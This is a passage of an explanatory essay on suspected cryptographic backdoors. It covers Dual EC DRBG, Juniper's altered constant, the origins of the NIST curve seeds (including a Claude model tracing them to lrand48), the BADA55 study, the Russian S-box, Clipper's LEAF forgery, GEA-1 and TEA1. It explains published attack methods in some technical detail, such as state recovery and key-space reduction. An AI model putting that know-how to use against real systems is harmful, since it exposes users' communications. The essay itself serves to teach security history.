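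RSA's later conduct is harder to excuse. Its chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the choice had helped RSA meet federal certification requirements. But RSA made the choice two years before NIST published its standard, and offering Dual EC as an option would have satisfied any customer who needed it. Reason's *Internet Security Encryption Company Denies Having Secret Contracts With the NSA* reports that, according to Menn's sources, the NSA also cited RSA's adoption of Dual EC when arguing for its inclusion in that standard. After the warnings of 2007, RSA kept Dual EC as the default for another six years. At least nine speakers pulled out of the company's 2014 conference, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014).

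### Attacks on real software

An attack on paper may fail in practice, because real protocols reveal only fragments of the generator's output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested four libraries. They didn't know the NSA's d, so they replaced the constants in each library with a pair whose d they had chosen, and then tried to decrypt connections using a cluster of 16 processors:

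| Library | Worst-case time to recover the state |
|---|---|
| RSA's BSAFE for C | About 2 seconds |
| RSA's BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft's SChannel | 1 to 3 hours |
| OpenSSL | Did not run with Dual EC |

The certified version of OpenSSL contained a bug that made it fail its self-test whenever someone switched on Dual EC. The testing laboratory had missed the bug, and probably nobody had ever used the feature. In May 2014, a month after Checkoway and colleagues posted their results, Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive side, said that nobody had managed to carry out the attack in real life.

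The slower times come from a quirk of TLS, which sends only 28 random bytes in a row. That is two fewer than a full block of Dual EC output, so the attacker must guess another 16 bits and check about 2³¹ candidates. In 2008 an NSA employee, Margaret Salter, and a contractor, Eric Rescorla, proposed a TLS extension called Extended Random, in which each side sends a longer random number. The extension would do no harm with a sound generator, but with Dual EC it brings the search back down to 2¹⁵ candidates.

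The proposal said the Defense Department wanted the public random numbers to be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that this would prevent. Matthew Green, who worked on the tests, says in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that the NSA did not share its motives with Rescorla. The IETF never adopted the extension, but RSA built it into BSAFE, though it was switched off in the copy the researchers studied. It later turned up switched on in ordinary Canon printers, which suggests RSA had not reserved it for government customers.

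### What is known about the NSA's intent

Kelsey has confirmed that Dual EC and its constants came from the NSA. Johnson's email shows that the agency blocked a method of choosing Q that would have removed the suspicion. Bernstein and colleagues conclude from the Certicom patent papers that the agency knew of the attack by April 2005, more than a year before NIST published the standard.

Nobody outside the NSA is known to have seen d. The claim that the agency kept the number is an inference, and the claim that it used the number to read anyone's traffic is a further one. Former and serving officials have given a more innocent account. George says the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt anything so slow, and was happy for others to choose their own points. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped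 its support as soon as researchers found the potential trapdoor. He called its failure to do so regrettable and said the cost to the Defense Department of switching did not justify it.

This account explains why the NSA wanted its own points certified, but not why it would forbid Johnson to talk about a safer Q. If the agency had no use for d, allowing the safer method would have done it no harm. If Menn's sources are right, the NSA also paid a software company to make Dual EC the default for customers around the world, which doesn't fit the account either. Hales considers it no accident that an agency full of expert cryptographers produced a design with the structure of a Diffie–Hellman exchange.

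The best argument against a deliberate back door was Schneier's doubt in 2007 that such an obvious trapdoor made sense. That argument is much weaker now, because companies shipped Dual EC even though the trapdoor was obvious. Each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation, but a deliberate back door explains the evidence as a whole much better than a series of coincidences does.

### Juniper's constant

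Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, appeared to have avoided the problem. Its NetScreen devices ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between sites such as a company's offices. When NIST withdrew its support for Dual EC in 2013, Juniper told customers that its software, ScreenOS, was safe because it used Juniper's own Q and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would hide the raw numbers an attacker needs.

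In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software. They found that in 2012 someone had got into Juniper's source code, replaced Juniper's Q with another, and changed the expected answer in a self-test to match. Juniper then shipped the intruder's constant in official releases for more than three years.

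The second generator should have made the swap useless, but it never ran. The routine that fetched numbers from Dual EC set a shared counter to 32, and the loop that should have run the second generator worked only while that counter was 31 or less. ScreenOS therefore returned raw Dual EC output. The bug dated from 2008, in the same release in which Juniper added Dual EC. In that release, the random numbers that the device sent openly at the start of a connection also grew from 20 bytes to 32, and a practical attack needs at least 26.

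To confirm this, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and connected to it in three configurations. They decrypted each connection using only its recorded traffic.

As far as Checkoway and colleagues can tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. It is not known whether anyone ever had the d for Juniper's original Q, because the company has not said how it generated the point, even after a congressional hearing. The intruder is also unidentified in their account. Juniper first repaired the code by restoring the original Q, and it agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the research.

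Juniper's case also shows that an intruder can take over a weakness meant for "nobody but us" without stealing the secret number. The intruder changed the constant, which created a new secret number that only the intruder held. Testing the altered devices' output would not have revealed the change, because the output looked just as random as before. Juniper's customers included the federal government.

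### Why published warnings were not enough

Academics found the bias in NIST's draft in about three months, and 14 months after the final version appeared, Shumow and Ferguson showed publicly that it could have a hidden key. Their warnings had little effect because NIST, the only body that could withdraw the standard, left it in force. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) acknowledges that people had raised both problems during development and that either should have kept Dual EC out of the standard. He blames NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and an editing committee that ignored or played down outsiders' comments. Readers also could not easily allow for the NSA's influence, because the document listed two NIST employees as its only authors.

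Certification made matters worse. It is supposed to protect buyers who can't judge cryptography for themselves, but it required vendors to use the suspect points. The laboratories also missed the bug in OpenSSL and the idle generator in ScreenOS. They checked whether products followed the standard, which doesn't protect buyers when the standard itself is flawed.

Most people who depended on Dual EC did not know it. A company that bought a device containing BSAFE had no reason to ask which random number generator it used. Cryptographers had dismissed the algorithm in 2007 and stopped looking for it, so few knew that RSA had made it the default in BSAFE.

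Some things limited the damage. NIST's standard included three faster generators, so vendors who compared them had good reason to choose one of those over Dual EC. The IETF refused to adopt Extended Random, which kept it out of nearly all other software. Freedom of information requests later uncovered many of the internal documents that show how NIST came to accept Dual EC.

The attack on Dual EC had been public for six years, but NIST's change of position had the quickest effect. In December 2013, three months after NIST advised against using Dual EC, Kelsey reported that many vendors had scrambled to remove or disable it.

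## Unexplained constants and how their origin can be checked

After Dual EC, people looked again at other constants that the NSA had supplied. The most important were in five elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 and much of the web came to rely on. There was no known attack on these curves, but nobody outside the NSA knew where their constants came from.

A constant can be suspect even when no attack is publicly known, because public tests detect only published weaknesses. For example, a designer who has privately discovered that one curve in a million is easy to break can search for such a curve and publish it. An honest designer who picks a curve at random will almost certainly avoid the weak ones.

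### Hashing a seed

Designers can reassure outsiders by showing that they had little room to choose their constants. A "nothing-up-my-sleeve" number, named after the magician's gesture, comes from a simple source unrelated to cryptography. For example, the NSA took the 64 round constants in SHA-256, a successor to SHA-1, from the cube roots of the first 64 primes.

For the elliptic curves, the NSA followed a different procedure from an ANSI standard, X9.62:

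1. Pick any 160-bit number as the seed.
2. Hash the seed with SHA-1, and use the output to set the coefficient b in y² = x³ − 3x + b.
3. Count the points on the curve. If the number is unsuitable (for these five curves it has to be prime), start again with another seed.
4. Publish the seed along with the curve.

Anyone can repeat the second and third steps and confirm that the seed produces the curve. This check stops a designer from starting with a weak curve and working back to a seed, because nobody can run the hash function in reverse. It would have been enough to settle doubts about the origin of Dual EC's Q.

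But hashing does not stop a designer from trying many seeds. If one curve in 2ᵏ has a secret weakness, the chance of finding a weak curve within N seeds is:

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ

This comes to about 63% when N is 2ᵏ, and 95% when N is three times that. To exploit a one-in-a-million weakness, a designer therefore needs to try roughly a million seeds, or a few hundred times more if the curve must also have a prime number of points. The designer then publishes the seed that worked, which looks as random as any other 160-bit number, and nobody can tell from it how many others the designer threw away. Checking the origin of a curve made from a hashed seed therefore requires checking the origin of the seed.

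### The freedom in innocent choices

One response is to demand a seed from an innocent source, such as the digits of π. Bernstein, Tanja Lange and six colleagues examined how much this helps in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), known as the BADA55 study. They imagine a central authority, Jerry, who proposes a curve together with supporting data such as a seed. The public accepts the curve if it and the data pass some test. Jerry secretly knows of a weakness and wants the public to accept a curve that has it. The study estimates how difficult such sabotage would be under different tests. It does not examine which real standards, if any, have been sabotaged.

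| What the public demands | What Jerry can still vary | Rarest weakness Jerry can target |
|---|---|---|
| The curve passes published security tests | The coefficients themselves | No fixed limit, if Jerry can construct a weak curve |
| The coefficient is the hash of a published seed | The seed | Depends on Jerry's computing power |
| The seed comes from a natural constant, as in the curves of Brainpool, a German industry group | The constant, the hash function and the way digits become bits | About one curve in a million |
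| The curve is the simplest that meets stated goals, as in Microsoft's "NUMS" curves | The goals and the form of the curve | About one curve in 100,000 |

The third row is surprising because a designer who says "we hashed π" still had many choices. The designer could have used e or the square root of 2, picked another hash function, or counted upwards from the seed in a different way. Each choice has a respectable justification, and the number of combinations grows quickly. To demonstrate this, the researchers published a curve that they had derived from the cosine of 1 by a plausible-looking recipe. One of its coefficients, written in hexadecimal (base 16), contains the digits BADA55. Those digits are harmless, but the researchers got them by trying one plausible recipe after another, as a saboteur would to get a weak curve.

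The figures in the table depend on the researchers' judgement of what the public would accept, and a stricter public would leave Jerry fewer options. Bernstein also has a stake in the question because he designed Curve25519, a rival to the NIST curves that appeals to people who want few unexplained choices, a quality cryptographers call rigidity. Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, calls rigidity overrated because reasonable people disagree about which choice is best. The BADA55 study partly supports this view, since even its strictest rule leaves the designer some freedom. But the amount of freedom matters a great deal, because a designer with 100,000 options can exploit only a weakness that affects a large share of all curves, and other researchers are more likely to notice such a weakness.

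### The NIST curves

The five curves are P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, and the numbers give the size of the prime in bits. The seed for P-256, the most widely used, is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. NIST published them, but for more than two decades outsiders could confirm only that they produced the curves.

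The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced the curves in 1997. He recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter added so the program could try successive versions. Bob Reiter, the Bob in the joke, wrote the code and could not remember the details either. According to an acquaintance whom Valsorda quotes, the agency had replaced or upgraded Solinas's computer and the phrase was lost. When the controversy began, Solinas, who died in 2023, tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched.

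Most specialists were not worried. Koblitz and Menezes had argued in 2015 that the NSA could not plausibly have chosen a seed to exploit a secret weakness, because the weakness would have had to affect a huge number of curves. There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible values of b for P-256. If the NSA had tried 2⁶⁰ seeds, 16 times as many trials as a full search for a DES key, it could have expected to find a weak curve only if at least 2¹⁹⁶ curves were weak. Koblitz and Menezes doubted that everyone else could have missed a family of weak curves that large.

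Valsorda also points out that a curve's seed, unlike the constants in Dual EC, comes with no secret number, because it is only the input to a hash. If the NSA had chosen a weak curve, anyone else who discovered the weakness could have exploited it too, so the agency's only advantage would have been knowing about it.

The argument about size had a gap, however. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described to Koblitz and Menezes a technique that would have let a designer with 2⁷⁰ possible seeds target a hypothetical class of only 2⁶¹ weak curves. Nobody has shown that such a class exists, but it would be far easier to overlook than a class of 2¹⁹⁶.

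The doubts also did some harm even without an attack. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Shannon Robinson (2026) says that people became sceptical because they had no answer, and that this kind of doubt erodes trust. Robinson writes for the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

In October 2023 Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered $12,288 for the phrases behind the five seeds, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. Eleven other people helped fund the prize. In the announcement, Valsorda invited password crackers to try English sentences about Jerry, with or without a full stop and with the counter in various formats. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that nobody serious would worry about the seeds once someone found an intelligible English phrase behind them.

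That prediction was probably right about people's reactions, but a phrase would have been fairly weak evidence. The BADA55 study explains that a saboteur could vary the wording, punctuation, names and counter. Ten places in a sentence with eight options each would give 2³⁰ similar versions to choose from. Valsorda acknowledged that finding a phrase would not completely settle how much freedom the NSA had.

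### How Claude found the origin

The NSA did not generate the seeds from a phrase. In October 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that an internal version of its AI model, Claude, had found their true origin in less than half an hour. An employee had asked the model how the NSA generated the seeds, without mentioning the joke.

Claude started from the idea that a programmer in the 1990s would have used a random number generator that came with the computer. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), it wrote a scanner that checked the published seeds against 34 combinations of such generators. The first clue came from another group of NIST curves, the binary curves, which use a different kind of arithmetic. The seed for one of these, B-233, splits into five blocks of 32 bits:

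74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3

Every block begins with a digit from 0 to 7, so its first bit is 0. The same is true of the seeds for B-283, B-409 and B-571. This pattern is typical of lrand48, a function in the C standard library, because it produces 31 random bits and leaves the top bit of a 32-bit block as 0. Anthropic put the odds of the match arising by chance at one in 5,810, which made it a good lead but not proof.

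The generator behind lrand48 keeps a 48-bit state X and updates it with a fixed rule:

X → 25214903917 × X + 11, keeping only the last 48 bits

This is fine for a game but unsafe for secrets, because anyone who knows the state can run the rule backwards as easily as forwards. For example, take the rule X → 5X + 3, keeping the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, the states are 7, 6, 1, 8, 11. Each step can be reversed by subtracting 3, multiplying by 13 and again keeping the remainder. Multiplying by 13 undoes multiplication by 5 because 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 1. Starting from 11, this gives 8, 1, 6 and 7.

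Claude needed the real generator's state before it could run the generator backwards. A block in a binary-curve seed contains 31 of the state's 48 bits. A computer can quickly try all 131,072 possibilities for the other 17 bits and compare the results with the next block.

The prime curves, the ones people use, were harder. The NSA's program had taken only one byte from each step of the generator, so 40 bits of each state were missing. But each state follows from the last by simple multiplication and addition, so the missing bits satisfy a set of linear equations. Claude solved these with a standard method, the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which searches for unusually small solutions.

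It then ran the generator back to its initial state. The function that sets this state, srand48, fills the upper 32 bits with a number the programmer supplies and the lower 16 with a fixed pattern. The supplied number turned out to be the time on the computer's clock, in seconds since the start of 1970.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing a separate program. It passes the clock time to srand48, draws 20 bytes for a candidate seed, and builds the curve. If the curve is unsuitable, it draws the next 20 bytes. Valsorda calls the function drand48 where Anthropic says lrand48, but both read the same internal state. Six starting times produce ten published seeds, including five for sample curves in the ANSI standard:

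| Start of the run (UTC) | Published curves from that run | Suitable curves left unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | Three 239-bit ANSI samples | 5 |
| 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | P-192 and two other 192-bit ANSI samples | 2 |
| 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | P-521 | 0 |
| 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | P-256 | 1 |
| 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | P-384 | 0 |
| 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | P-224 | 3 |

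P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate in its run. If the clock was right, the run began on a Friday evening in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

Coincidence cannot explain the match. A generator with a 48-bit state can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte seeds. A seed from some other source would therefore have at most a 1 in 2¹¹² chance of being among them, and all ten seeds were. Readers can also run Valsorda's program themselves, so they don't have to rely on Anthropic, which had an interest in publicising its model.

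### How much room the clock left

Someone at the NSA could still have run the program many times and kept the result that suited the agency. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* notes that there is no sign of how often the program ran. But runs that start in the same second give identical results, so the program could have produced at most one distinct result per second.

The following is a calculation from the dates in the table. The first and last known runs began 27,896,584 seconds apart, which is about 2²⁵. It assumes that the designer:

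- could have chosen any second in that period as the start time
- fixed the generator and the rules for accepting curves before seeing any results
- published the first suitable curve from each run.

The last assumption is false, because the program skipped some suitable curves, and the second is impossible to verify. So it is worth seeing how much the limit moves when the designer has more freedom:

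| What the designer could choose for each curve | Options | Weak curves needed for one expected hit |
|---|---|---|
| Any second between the first and last known runs | 2²⁴·⁷ | 1 in 28 million |
| The same, and any of the first 16 suitable curves | 2²⁸·⁷ | 1 in 446 million |
| Any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 | 2²⁹·⁹ | 1 in 1 billion |
| The same, and any of the 34 generator combinations that Claude tested | 2³⁵ | 1 in 34 billion |

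The third row is Valsorda's allowance of "barely 30 bits" of freedom. Bernstein and Lange's technique needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many possibilities, so Valsorda considers it ruled out. Even the fourth row would require at least 2²²¹ weak curves of P-256's size. This makes Koblitz and Menezes's argument much stronger, because it no longer depends on guessing how many seeds the NSA could try.

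A simpler argument also suggests that the seeds were not sabotaged. ANSI's procedure did not require submitters to explain where seeds came from, so a saboteur at the NSA could have submitted any 160-bit number. Tying the seeds to a clock would have ruled out most of those numbers. A saboteur might have accepted that limit to create a cover story, but the NSA never claimed that the seeds came from a clock, and its own mathematician gave a different account that nobody could confirm.

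### What remains unexplained

It is still unclear why the NSA skipped some curves that seem suitable. Valsorda's program finds 21 suitable curves up to the last published one in each run, but the NSA published only ten. In the run that produced P-256, for example, the NSA skipped candidate 876, which met every known requirement. Valsorda had already worked out one undocumented rule, which rejects a curve if its number of points takes more bits to write than the prime does. No rule he tried explains the other rejections.

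Valsorda suggests two innocent explanations. The program may have used the same generator while checking curves, which would have consumed some of its output, but the gaps are not regular enough to fit this well. Or a bug may have made the program reject suitable curves about half the time. A bug is plausible because counting the points on a curve, which takes minutes with today's software, was cutting-edge work in 1997. ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* reports that Anthropic also finds malicious selection implausible. Even if someone chose the curves by hand, picking P-256 over one earlier curve would add one bit of freedom, and picking P-224, the fourth suitable curve in its run, would add two.

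The seed for the binary curve B-163 also remains unexplained. Its first digit is 8, so it does not fit the pattern in the other four binary seeds, which come from the same generator but with the clock value halved. According to Valsorda, hardly anyone uses the binary curves, so the question is mainly of historical interest.

Each standard also fixes a base point, which users multiply by their private keys. Claude traced the base points of P-192 and five sample curves to the random number generator in FreeLIP, a mathematical library by Arjen Lenstra. Nobody has explained the base points of the other four NIST curves. Dual EC's weakness lay in a secret relation between two points. Ordinary key generation uses only one, so an unexplained base point does not create the same weakness there.

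The choice of base point makes almost no difference to how well the curve protects private keys. Suppose an attacker could find private keys only when the base point was G. To find k from kH, where H is another base point, the attacker would find the numbers that multiply G to give H and kH, then divide the second number by the first. This works for any H because the curve has a prime number of points. If one base point is weak in this way, all of them are, so a designer gains nothing by picking a special one.

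### The Russian table

Learning where the NIST seeds came from made the curves look better, but similar research made two Russian standards look worse. The hash function Streebog and the cipher Kuznyechik, which became standards in 2012 and 2015, share an S-box, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) developed both standards with the company InfoTeCS. The designers said they had generated tables at random until one met their requirements, but they gave outsiders no way to repeat the search.

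In 2016 the French cryptographer Léo Perrin, with Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko, showed that a few operations on 4-bit numbers could reproduce the Russian table. In 2019 Perrin found a much neater description. Mathematicians can treat the 256 bytes as a number system with its own addition and multiplication that contains a smaller system of 16 bytes. Multiplying the 15 nonzero members of the smaller system by a fixed nonzero byte gives a set of 15 bytes, and there are 17 such sets. Adding a fixed byte to all 16 members gives a block of 16 bytes, and there are 16 such blocks. The table sends each of 16 sets into its own block, filling all but one place. It sends the 17th set and the byte zero to the 16 remaining places.

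There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways to arrange the 256 byte values, and only about 2⁸³ of them fit Perrin's description, so the odds against finding one by chance are around 2¹⁶⁰¹ to one. The designers have denied building in any secret structure, but no plausible amount of random searching would produce this table.

The pattern does not prove that there is a backdoor, and nobody has published a practical attack that uses it. Designers often give tables a mathematical structure to make them stronger or faster, and AES has one that its designers explained in full. But strength is a poor explanation for the undisclosed structure of the Russian table, which is weaker than the well-known AES table by the test that IBM applied to DES. That test counts how many inputs lead from one difference to another, and the worst case is eight out of 256 for the Russian table and four for AES. Users have good reason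 to ask for a better explanation before relying on either standard.

### What an origin can prove

Knowing a constant's origin is useful because it limits how many options the designer had. The size of that limit depends on when the designer fixed the recipe for generating the constant. A designer who announces the recipe first and then runs it once has no options left. If the recipe is published only with the result, as BADA55's was, outsiders have to count the other recipes the designer might have used.

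A missing or mistaken account is weaker evidence of sabotage than it may seem. IBM and the NSA did not explain the DES tables because the tables were strong. Solinas apparently misremembered a few lines of code from decades earlier, and the seeds turned out to be completely mundane. The Russian designers' account of a random search is more troubling because it conflicts with the pattern in their table, which a faulty memory of the search would not explain.

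Proving that a standard's constants were chosen innocently does not rule out other weaknesses. SHA-0 was flawed because it lacked a one-bit shift, which had nothing to do with where its constants came from. A well-documented elliptic curve would also still be vulnerable to an attack that breaks all elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could carry out. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, but expects post-quantum signatures to replace them soon.

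The recovery of the NIST seeds also depended on luck, since Claude could run lrand48 backwards only because it is a poor random number generator. If the NSA had used physical noise, the best source for secret keys, nobody could ever have shown that the seeds were chosen honestly, even though they would have been. A standards body can avoid this problem by publishing its program in advance and naming a future public event, such as a lottery draw, as the source of the seed. Outsiders can then run the program after the draw and get the same curve.

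## Secret specifications, from Clipper to police radio

Outsiders could trace the NIST seeds only because NIST had published them. Some other agencies and standards bodies have published much less about their standards, and a few have kept the whole cipher secret.

Users of any cipher must keep their keys secret. Designers may also keep the reasons for their choices secret, as IBM and the NSA did with the DES tables, while publishing everything needed to build or attack the cipher. Or they may withhold the specification, the full description of how the cipher works. Someone whose key leaks can pick a new one. But if a cipher is safe only while its specification is secret, one leak endangers every device that uses it, and replacing those devices can take decades.

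### The case for secrecy and the case against

A government may want to withhold a specification to keep adversaries from copying a good cipher. If an intelligence agency designed the cipher, the specification may also reveal methods the agency uses to protect its own secrets. Secrecy also slows attackers, who have to obtain the cipher before they can study it.

When a specification is secret, outsiders cannot look for faults, and users who hear of one can't easily tell whether it is a mistake or a backdoor. Secrecy may also fail to stop the people it is meant to stop. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) argue that confidentiality agreements hold back academics much more than spies or criminals, who can steal a document or take a device apart.

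Secrecy does the least harm when a specification's author is also its user. The NSA can keep the ciphers for the US government's most secret messages secret because it employs people to test them. A power company that buys an encrypted radio has no such staff, and it can't hire anyone to examine a cipher that is kept secret.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a system for encrypting phone calls that the police could still tap. Its main component was the Clipper chip, which used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes the chip as a drop-in replacement for a DES chip. The government would hold a copy of a key for every chip, an arrangement called key escrow. This backdoor was public, but critics could not rule out a second, secret one inside Skipjack.

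A call began like this:

1. The two chips used a fresh 80-bit session key for the call.
2. The caller's chip encrypted the session key with its own permanent unit key. It added its ID number and a 16-bit checksum, then encrypted the whole package with a family key common to all the chips.
3. It sent this package, called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), to the other chip, which would not decrypt the call without a valid one.

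Police with a court order could open the LEAF with the family key and read the chip's ID. Two escrow agents each held one part of that chip's unit key. The police could combine the parts to recover the session key and listen to the call.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, by five outside experts (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), gives the government's reasons for classifying Skipjack. Publishing the algorithm would have revealed design techniques used in ciphers that protected classified data. It would also have let people build devices that worked with Clipper chips but sent no usable LEAF, giving them strong encryption that the police couldn't tap.

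### The five reviewers

NIST had invited eleven experts, on condition that they got security clearances and did not reveal how Skipjack worked. Six declined. The five who accepted included Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They first met on 21 June 1993 and reported on 28 July.

The reviewers saw "no significant risk" that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. They estimated that it would take 36 years for searching Skipjack's keys to become as cheap as searching DES keys was then. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer, and the reviewers assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months, which gives 24 × 1.5 = 36 years. They added that Skipjack would remain secure even if its design became public.

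Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years of effort, so they concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher. They also ran some tests on a computer at the NSA, with help from NSA programmers. They left the rest of the system, including the LEAF, for a later report.

### Blaze's forged LEAFs

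Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the fault in the LEAF while experimenting with a prototype card that used the same escrow system. He described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip does not have the caller's unit key, so it can't check that the LEAF contains the session key and has to rely on the checksum.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 values, so about one random number in 65,536 will pass as a valid LEAF. A user can try random numbers until one works and send that instead of the real LEAF. Skipjack still fully protects the call, but the police can't use the fake LEAF to decrypt it. *LEAF forgery* (1994), a mailing-list post written with Blaze's permission, called the trick "idiotically simple".

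*NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994) reproduces NIST's reply that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. NIST was right about security, since the forgery did not expose anyone's calls, but the wiretaps now depended on users not using the forgery. Blaze's trick also undercut one of the reasons for classifying Skipjack, the government's fear that people who knew the design would build devices to evade the wiretaps. Blaze had evaded them with official hardware and no knowledge of the design.

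### Can selected experts replace publication?

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. They used a new variant of differential cryptanalysis that rules out keys that would produce impossible differences. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and nobody has published an attack on all 32 rounds that is faster than trying every key. The five reviewers had been right about the cipher, though by a thin margin.

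Their review was still a poor substitute for publication. Readers could not check its reasoning, so they had to trust five people whom the government had chosen and who depended on the NSA for much of their information. The review also ended after five weeks, whereas researchers can keep looking for new attacks on a published cipher, such as the one on 31 rounds. The panel's schedule did not cover the part of the system that turned out to be faulty. A panel like this cannot show people who doubt it that a design is sound, but it can make a crude fraud less likely. That is useful when publication really is impossible, as governments say it is for some classified AI tests.

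### GEA-1: a 64-bit key with 40 bits of strength

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, completed GEA-1 in 1998 to encrypt data on second-generation mobile phones. Its Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) designed the cipher. ETSI's *Specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption Algorithm (GEA)* (1998) shows that the cipher had to be exportable and, within that limit, as strong as possible. Six national authorities confirmed that it was exportable in principle. Manufacturers and network operators could get the specification if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but SAGE did not share its evaluation.

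The public report called GEA-1's security "adequate" and mentioned a 64-bit key. A careful reader could have guessed that export rules had limited the cipher's strength, but not by how much. The report also listed eleven standard statistical tests that GEA-1 had passed. Such tests check whether a cipher's output looks random, and a cipher can pass them even if its key is easy to find.

In 2021 researchers from Germany, France and Norway published the first outside analysis of the cipher. They had received the cipher from an anonymous source and checked that it was genuine, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021).

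GEA-1 has three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. The cipher combines their output streams by exclusive OR to make the keystream that encrypts the data. The key determines the registers' starting states. A and C together hold 64 bits, so they should have 2⁶⁴ possible joint starting states, but the researchers found that they have only 2⁴⁰.

An attacker who can guess part of a message, such as a standard header, can work out the matching piece of keystream, z. If a, b and c are the outputs of the three registers, then:

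z = a ⊕ b ⊕ c, so b = z ⊕ a ⊕ c

The attacker makes a table of B's output for each of its 2³² starting states. Then, for each of the 2⁴⁰ starting states of A and C, the attacker calculates the output B would need to have produced and looks it up in the table. A match reveals the starting states of all three registers, and the attacker can work back from there to the key. If A and C could start in all 2⁶⁴ states, this would be no quicker than trying every key.

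The original attack needed about 44 GiB of memory. In *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Amzaleg and Dinur cut this to 4 MiB and recovered keys on a laptop in an average of two and a half hours. They note that their techniques became public long after GEA-1, but that intelligence agencies may have had similar ones earlier.

The weakness was almost certainly deliberate. The 2021 team tested random registers of the same kind and concluded that such a weakness was about as likely to arise by chance as getting all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, or roughly 1 in 200 trillion. ETSI did not dispute this, and a spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* said the organisation had followed export rules that limited GEA-1's strength.

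The standards had barred GEA-1 from new phones since 2013, but the researchers still found it in current Android phones and iPhones. The danger to users was small by then, because most traffic had moved to newer networks and had extra encryption. After the disclosure, the industry added a test to check that new phones did not support GEA-1. ETSI also decided to phase out GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, which was also weak, though apparently not on purpose.

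### TEA1: a police radio cipher with a 32-bit key

TETRA is an ETSI radio standard from the 1990s that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use around the world. ETSI published most of the standard but kept its four ciphers secret. It reserved TEA2 for emergency services in Europe and offered TEA3 to those elsewhere. TEA1 and TEA4 were for general use, though hardly anyone adopted TEA4.

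Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, who work at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. The radio stored them in encrypted form and ran them in a protected part of a chip. The researchers exploited a programming error to take control of the radio's software, then measured how long the chip took to decrypt data that they fed it. Tiny differences in timing revealed the key to the encrypted ciphers.

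TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key, but its first step reduces it to 32 bits, which are the only key material the later steps use. Meijer and colleagues could try every 32-bit key in about 52 seconds on one graphics card. To recognise the right one, they used control messages that TETRA networks send several times. Each copy looks different when encrypted, but the correct key decrypts them all to the same text. An eavesdropper can do this without transmitting anything and can also decrypt old recordings.

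The team reported its findings to the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and published them in 2023. By then researchers in Bochum had also received TEA1 from an anonymous source and noticed the same weakness, but they did not plan to publish it. At least two groups of outsiders had therefore learned ETSI's secret, and there is no way to know how many intelligence services had learned it too.

### ETSI's defence

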